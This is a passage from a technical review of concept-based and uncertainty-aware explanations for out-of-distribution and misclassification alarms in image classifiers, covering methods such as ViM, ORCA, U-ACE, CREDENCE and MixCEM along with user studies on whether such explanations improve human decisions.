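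$$p(x \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\tilde x \in \mathcal{D}} \kappa\big(g(x), g(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $g$ gives an image's representation and $\kappa$ is larger for representations that are closer together. The method applies this formula to the training images and to groups of labelled validation images. Let $P_{a,b}(x)$ be the density of validation images that belong to class $a$ and that the classifier labelled $b$. If the classifier labels the new image $\hat c$, there are three checks:

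- The image is **OOD** if the density of training images around it is lower than around any training image.
- It is a **boundary** case if $\sum_{c \neq \hat c} P_{c,c}(x)$ is high, which means that it lies near correctly labelled images of other classes.
- It is a **commonly misclassified** case if $\sum_{c \neq \hat c} P_{c,\hat c}(x)$ is high, which means that it lies near images that the classifier wrongly labelled $\hat c$.

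Suppose the classifier labels a digit as a 4, and both sums have a threshold of 0.2. If the density is 0.35 for correctly labelled 9s and 0.05 for 9s mistaken for 4s, the digit is a boundary case. If the densities were swapped, it would be a commonly misclassified case. An image can also belong to both categories.

A counterfactual like CLUE's suits an image near a decision boundary. For a type of image the model often misclassifies, showing the earlier mistakes it resembles may be more useful. Only an OOD image needs an explanation of what is unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues recommend labelled data from the new region for OOD images and suggest fine-tuning for boundary cases, while misclassified images far from a boundary may need a different representation or training set.

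The test used ordinary digits, artificial digits designed to be ambiguous, and pictures of clothes as the out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The F1-scores were 1.00 for OOD images, 0.96 for boundary cases and 0.92 for commonly misclassified ones. Clothes are easy to tell from digits, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the method would handle harder cases. Under feature collapse, an unfamiliar image would lie in a dense region of the feature space, so the method would not classify it as OOD.

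The method also showed that different uncertainty estimates flag different images. With an ensemble, almost all of the most uncertain 5% of images were clothes. With Monte Carlo dropout, some of the clothes were among the least uncertain images. Roberts and colleagues relied on dropout, so their "uncertain" concepts may have missed some OOD images. Images that pass none of the three checks have no identified reason for their uncertainty, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some of those predictions may still deserve trust.

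### Whether reasons lead to better decisions

A correct reason is useful only if it helps someone make a better decision. The most relevant recent experiment is in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026). Their method reconstructs an input from the classifier's internal representation, then multiplies each feature's reconstruction error by the feature's importance to the prediction. The uncertainty score is the sum of these products, so the explanation always adds up to the score.

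Five medical experts judged blood cell images with the uncertainty score alone and then with feature-level reasons as well. Their confidence in correct predictions rose after they saw the reasons, and their confidence in incorrect ones fell. This is the desired effect, but the group was very small, and the experts had also spent more time on each case by the time they judged it with the reasons.

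A warning that gives no reason can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. When the system told them it was withholding a prediction, they more often failed to give a treatment that the patient needed. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Stating a reason might prevent this misreading, but the experiment did not test that.

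Concepts can improve decisions about ordinary images. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested a classifier that detects named concepts and then uses them to identify birds. People were 82% to 83% accurate with the concepts, 79% with the predicted label alone and 73% without help, so most of the gain came from the label.

People may also overlook what a concept reveals about a model. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether a concept-based explanation indicated that the AI had used a scene's background. This is discouraging for explanations that name a background, such as "wavy surface of the sea".

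The largest direct comparison used text. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Everyone saw a certainty percentage and could open the evidence. One group also saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and another saw reasons for its verdict.

| Explanation | Accepted correct verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
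|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Percentage only | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The differences in acceptance were not statistically significant, but reasons reduced how often people checked all the evidence. Some participants also found the reasons for uncertainty confusing. A user shown a flagged photograph might similarly read "heavy rain" and stop looking at the picture.

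*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a similar problem with a language model. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more without making them better at finding its errors. A review of medical studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that explanations and uncertainty displays had both positive and negative effects.

None of these experiments gave people a concept as the reason for an OOD alarm, so they don't show whether such reasons help. A fairly simple trial could use the ruler photographs. Clinicians could see each flagged photograph with no reason, with the true cause, or with a plausible wrong cause such as blur, and then decide whether to trust the diagnosis, take a new photograph or ask a colleague. The wrong-cause group would be the most important, because it would measure how much damage a convincing but mistaken explanation does.

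## What a fixed set of concepts cannot explain

The ruler photographs are a fair test because anyone can add "ruler" to a list of concepts beforehand. But no list can include every object or fault that a model might encounter, so some alarms will have causes that the list doesn't cover.

### Novelty outside the concept space

Suppose an animal classifier represents each image with three numbers, and its explanations use two concepts, fur (1, 0, 0) and water (0, 1, 0). A typical photograph of a dog is represented as (3, 0, 1), and a new photograph as (3, 0, 4). Both score 3 for fur and 0 for water, so a bar chart of the concept scores would show nothing unusual about the new photograph. But the two concepts account only for the part (3, 0, 0). The remainder, (0, 0, 4), has a length of 4, compared with 1 for the dog.

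Some detectors respond to a remainder of this kind. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, introduced one that turns it into the logit of an imaginary extra class:

1. Find the principal space, which consists of the directions along which the training representations extend furthest from a chosen origin.
2. Remove the part of the new image's representation that lies in this space, and measure the length $\lVert r \rVert$ of what is left.
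3. Multiply the length by a constant $\alpha$, which makes the average result for training images equal to their average largest logit.
4. Add the result to the classifier's logits and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the ViM score, and a high score suggests an OOD input.

ViM ranks images in the same order as the simpler expression

$$\alpha \lVert r \rVert - \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)} ,$$

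which is the scaled remainder plus the energy score.

In the example, let the principal space be the plane of the two concepts, let the logits for "dog" and "fish" be the first two coordinates, and let $\alpha$ be 3. The expression is 3 − 3.05 = −0.05 for the dog and 12 − 3.05 = 8.95 for the new photograph, so the ViM score rises from 0.49 to over 0.999. The logits are the same for both images, so the entire difference of 9 comes from the third coordinate, and an explanation in terms of fur and water would omit the whole cause of the alarm.

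This part of the representation matters in real networks too. With ImageNet as the ID data, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 across four sets of OOD images, compared with 0.866 for the best existing detector. A simpler score, which measures how much of the representation the classifier's final layer ignores, reached 0.955 on photographs of textures, higher than any of the logit-based scores.

ViM's principal space is computed from the training representations, independently of any list of concepts, so the two will rarely coincide as neatly as they do here. A team can still check for the problem with detection completeness, which Choi and colleagues use. When the two photographs' representations are rebuilt from their concept scores alone, the results are identical, and ViM can no longer distinguish the photographs.

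### Reporting the remainder

The simplest remedy is to give the remainder its own bar. For the new photograph, the chart would show 0 units for fur, 0 for water and 9 for "unexplained". This doesn't identify the cause, but it stops the user from blaming fur or water.

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does something similar for a classifier's ordinary predictions. It first reproduces as many predictions as it can with a weighted sum of labelled attributes, then adds a few unlabelled directions from the network's own features to account for the rest. The attributes are fitted first because a model that fitted both at once could copy the classifier's final layer without using the attributes.

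A set of concepts that is nearly complete for an easy task can leave out a great deal in a harder one. For a classifier that distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes, six attributes, such as sky, floor and tree, reproduced 95.7% of the predictions, while a model with access to all the network's features reproduced 97.7%. With 16 kinds of scene, the attributes reproduced only 46.2%, compared with 78.0% for the full features. Adding eight unlabelled directions to the attributes was enough to close this gap.

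The researchers also looked at the images that most strongly activated the unlabelled directions, and recognised new concepts such as bowling alleys and castle-like buildings. A team could look for new concepts in the same way among flagged images with similar remainders. But the eight directions, like the latent axes of a VAE, are not unique, so another choice of axes might suggest different concepts.

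Choi and colleagues learn the concepts partly from auxiliary OOD images. This can also reduce what the concepts leave unexplained, but mainly for the kinds of novelty those images contain.

Neither remedy helps if the network doesn't represent the new feature. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, therefore look for the unexplained part in the image itself. They use a B-cos network, whose calculation for any one image reduces to a single set of weights that can be compared directly with the image. The weights resemble the image where the network accounts for it. Sivaprasad and Fritz define the novelty score as 1 minus the cosine between the weights and the image, and add it to an ordinary distance from the training data.

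They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies than the best earlier method on difficult benchmarks. The average gain was smaller, with a mean AUROC of 0.946 across eight values, compared with 0.939 for the next best method. On MVTec, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects with defects, the method reached 0.893, while PatchCore, which is specialized for small defects, reached 0.991. For defects like these, the method can also show which pixels the network failed to account for, so the user can locate the novelty but still has no word for it.

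### Missing features and new ones

Concepts learned from training images are better at describing what an image lacks than what is new in it. Suppose a vehicle classifier knows cars, buses and bicycles, and its detector flags an electric unicycle. The explanation could correctly list missing doors, pedals and handlebars, but the same list would fit a hoverboard or roller skis.

For some detectors, there may be little to explain beyond the absence of familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that detectors based on the largest logit work mainly because unfamiliar objects lack these features. They trained a network on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images of the other four activated about six.

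In another experiment, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and held out seven more. They blurred the object in each image to find out which features responded to it rather than to the background. In the held-out image with the lowest maximum logit, object-related features lowered the logit by 7.5 units compared with familiar images. Of that drop, 6.2 units came from features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the predicted class. Across all 857 held-out images, the same kind of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

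If the hypothesis is right, "no doors, no pedals, no handlebars" can be a faithful explanation of such an alarm, even if it is unhelpful. In that case, the explanation lacks a word for the unicycle as much because of the detector's limits as because of the vocabulary's.

Like ViM, other detectors use more information. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that training gives small weights to some features that would help reveal unknown objects. Their detector uses the features both before and after the classifier applies its weights, and it performed best with both. A list of missing features would only partly explain its alarms.

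### Concepts named in advance

A vocabulary doesn't have to come from the training images. CLIP can compare an image with any phrase, so a team can write down its concepts first. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* does this in a method called ORCA, which detects a classifier's mistakes:

1. Collect the same number of phrases, $K$, for each class. For the smaller datasets, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, for candidates and chose the most distinctive ones. "Humps on back" and "shaggy coat" are examples for a camel.
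2. Use CLIP to score the image against every phrase for every class, and keep the $K$ phrases with the highest scores.
3. Predict the class with the most phrases among these. The confidence is that class's share of the $K$ phrases.

If three of the top four phrases describe a camel and one describes a giraffe, the prediction is "camel" with a confidence of 0.75. A second version gives more weight to higher-ranked phrases. With four phrases, the weights are 0.336, 0.290, 0.229 and 0.145, so the confidence is 0.855 if the giraffe phrase ranks last and 0.664 if it ranks first.

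The reductions in false positives that the paper reports, 3.7% on ImageNet and 9.0% on EuroSAT, are in percentage points. When CLIP used only the class names, 72.9% of its wrong predictions on ImageNet passed a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct ones. ORCA lowered this to 69.2% on ImageNet and from 80.2% to 71.3% on EuroSAT, so most wrong predictions still passed on both datasets.

The two headline figures also come from different versions of ORCA. The basic version did better on ImageNet, where the weighted version scored 71.7%. The weighted version did better on EuroSAT, where the basic version scored 77.8%. Averaging the scores of each class's phrases without ranking them gave 71.3% on ImageNet and 77.5% on EuroSAT. The ranking helped only when the researchers picked the right version for the dataset.

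In one example from the ORCA paper, CLIP labelled a ship as a car in a picture that also showed a road. The top phrases included the car phrases "road vehicle" and "four wheels" and the truck phrases "cargo area" and "trailer". This mixture lowered ORCA's confidence, and the phrases suggest that the road caused the error.

The tests measured how well ORCA finds misclassified images of known classes, so they don't show how it would handle an unknown one. ORCA would still describe an electric unicycle with phrases written for cars and bicycles. Adding "electric unicycle" to the list requires no new training images, but somebody has to think of it first. A language model could propose a word after seeing the flagged image, but that word would describe the picture and might be unrelated to the alarm.

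### How well the words fit the network and the reader

Adding more words also creates problems. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a scene classifier using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for an ice hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with ADE20k, but a plaything and a road with Pascal.

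The same word could also refer to very different directions in the network. For 32 concepts common enough to study in both collections, the two versions of a concept vector were almost at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.1. Yet the vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC above 0.85. A "rock" score that works on both collections may therefore measure two different things, and neither version is guaranteed to work on an unfamiliar image.

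The researchers recommend using labelled photographs that resemble the classifier's training data. This is sensible for ordinary predictions, but an out-of-distribution image differs from those photographs by definition.

They also found that networks often learn the concepts less well than the classes they are meant to explain. They measured this with average precision, which is high when a model ranks the images that contain something above those that don't. Adjusted for how common each label was, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In an explanation of "bathroom", all five of the main concepts, including toilet and shower, were harder to recognise than the bathroom itself, so the network probably doesn't identify bathrooms by first finding these concepts.

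Readers also have limits. In one study, 125 people looked at a photograph, marked which concepts were present and guessed which of four classes the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 seconds | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 seconds | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 seconds | 64% |
| 10 example images | – | 12 seconds | 60% |

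The concepts gave little or no advantage over example images, which took less time. When participants chose how many concepts they wanted, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% picked 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer debugging a model might accept more concepts.

A larger vocabulary of concepts covers more kinds of novelty, but a reader can use only a small part of it. A system could keep thousands of concepts and show the eight that contributed most to the alarm. That would work only if the ranking is reliable, and this is doubtful for SAE features that change from one training run to the next.

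### Error bars for concepts

A bar chart also doesn't show how uncertain each score is. The scores are a network's estimates, and an OOD image is outside that network's training distribution, so a fur score of 3 may be less trustworthy for a strange photograph than for an ordinary one.

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, attach an error to each concept score. Their method, U-ACE, starts with the cosine between CLIP's representations of an image and a phrase, $\cos\theta$. It then searches the classifier for the direction whose scores, over a whole set of photographs, best match CLIP's scores for that phrase. The quality of the match is $\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now an angle rather than ViM's constant. The concept score and its error are

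$$m = \cos\theta\cos\alpha, \qquad s = \sin\theta\sin\alpha .$$

If CLIP gives a cosine of 0.8 for "fur" and the classifier has a perfectly matching direction, the score is 0.8 with no error. If the match is only 0.6, the score is 0.48 with an error of 0.48, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96.

U-ACE uses these errors to estimate how important each concept is to a class. It fits the classifier's logits with a weighted sum of the concept scores and pulls the weights of uncertain concepts towards zero. In a simplified case with many dimensions, the weight of concept $k$ is

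$$v_k = \frac{u_k^\top w}{\lVert u_k \rVert^2 + \lambda\sigma_k^2} ,$$

where $w$ is the direction the classifier uses, $u_k$ is the concept's average direction, $\sigma_k^2$ is the uncertainty about it and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. If $u_k$ and $w$ are the same vector of length 1, the weight is 1 when the direction is certain and 0.5 when $\lambda\sigma_k^2 = 1$.

This makes large vocabularies more practical. Piratla and colleagues used 2,020 candidate words to look for misleading features that people had already found in 40 ImageNet classes, such as the door that often appears with a doormat. U-ACE ranked a known feature among its top ten words for 25 classes, while two other methods based on CLIP did so for 14 and 22.

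U-ACE was also more stable when the researchers switched between ADE20k and Pascal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the importance it gave a concept changed by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the other methods. Pulling weights towards zero makes results more stable whether or not they are right. But U-ACE also came closest to the importances calculated from human labels, so the stability probably reflects some real improvement.

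The shift in that test was in the photographs used to build the explanation, and the method explains whole classes rather than single images. U-ACE's error estimates have not been shown to be accurate for an OOD input, and the formula gives a reason to doubt that they are. The angle $\alpha$ is fixed for each concept before the new image arrives, and $\sin\theta$ can't exceed 1, so the error can't exceed $\sin\alpha$. With a match of 0.99, the error is at most about 0.14, however unusual the image is. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that U-ACE doesn't account for gaps in CLIP's own knowledge.

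### Separating two kinds of concept uncertainty

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from disagreement instead of a formula. Its model, CREDENCE, predicts each concept with five small networks that read the same representation. The lowest and highest predictions form an interval, and the variance of the five predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. A separate output estimates the aleatoric uncertainty by learning how much human annotators disagreed.

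If the five networks give a concept probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.85 and the variance is 0.013. The concept intervals also determine a range for the final prediction. If a class has a weight of 2 on this concept and −1 on another whose interval is 0.2 to 0.3, the class's logit lies between 2 × 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.8 and 2 × 0.85 − 0.2 = 1.5.

CREDENCE has been tested only on text. The four datasets cover film and restaurant reviews, emotions and hateful posts, and the main experiments include no distribution shift. On the restaurant reviews, CREDENCE's epistemic uncertainty correlated at 0.287 with its errors, versus 0.189 for an ordinary ensemble of concept models. Its aleatoric uncertainty correlated at 0.785 with how often annotators marked a concept "unknown", versus 0.356 for the ensemble. But CREDENCE was trained on such marks, and without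 the output trained on them, its correlation fell to the ensemble's 0.356.

The design isn't specific to text, but applying it to OOD images would expose a weakness, because all five networks depend on one fixed representation. If that representation makes an unfamiliar animal look like a dog, all five may predict that it has a dog's fur, and the interval will be narrow and wrong.

### Concept models on shifted images

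In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested concept models on shifted images. When they added noise to photographs of birds, the concept predictions became significantly more uncertain. This is encouraging, since a user could take the extra uncertainty as a warning about the scores.

Many concept models let some information about an image bypass the concepts, because a list of named properties is rarely enough to identify a bird. In the experiments, this bypass carried unfamiliar information from noisy photographs into the prediction. Even after the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model was much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. A model without a bypass didn't have this problem.

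Their remedy, MixCEM, multiplies the bypass for each concept by $1 - H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability in bits. The factor is 0.92 at a probability of 0.99, 0.53 at 0.9 and 0 at 0.5, so the model relies less on the extra information as the concept's prediction becomes less certain. With this change, correcting concepts improved accuracy on both clean and shifted images in their experiments.

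The remedy works only if the concept predictions become uncertain when they should. If the network assigns 99% probability to dolphin skin when the image shows wet rubber, MixCEM lets 92% of the unfamiliar information through.
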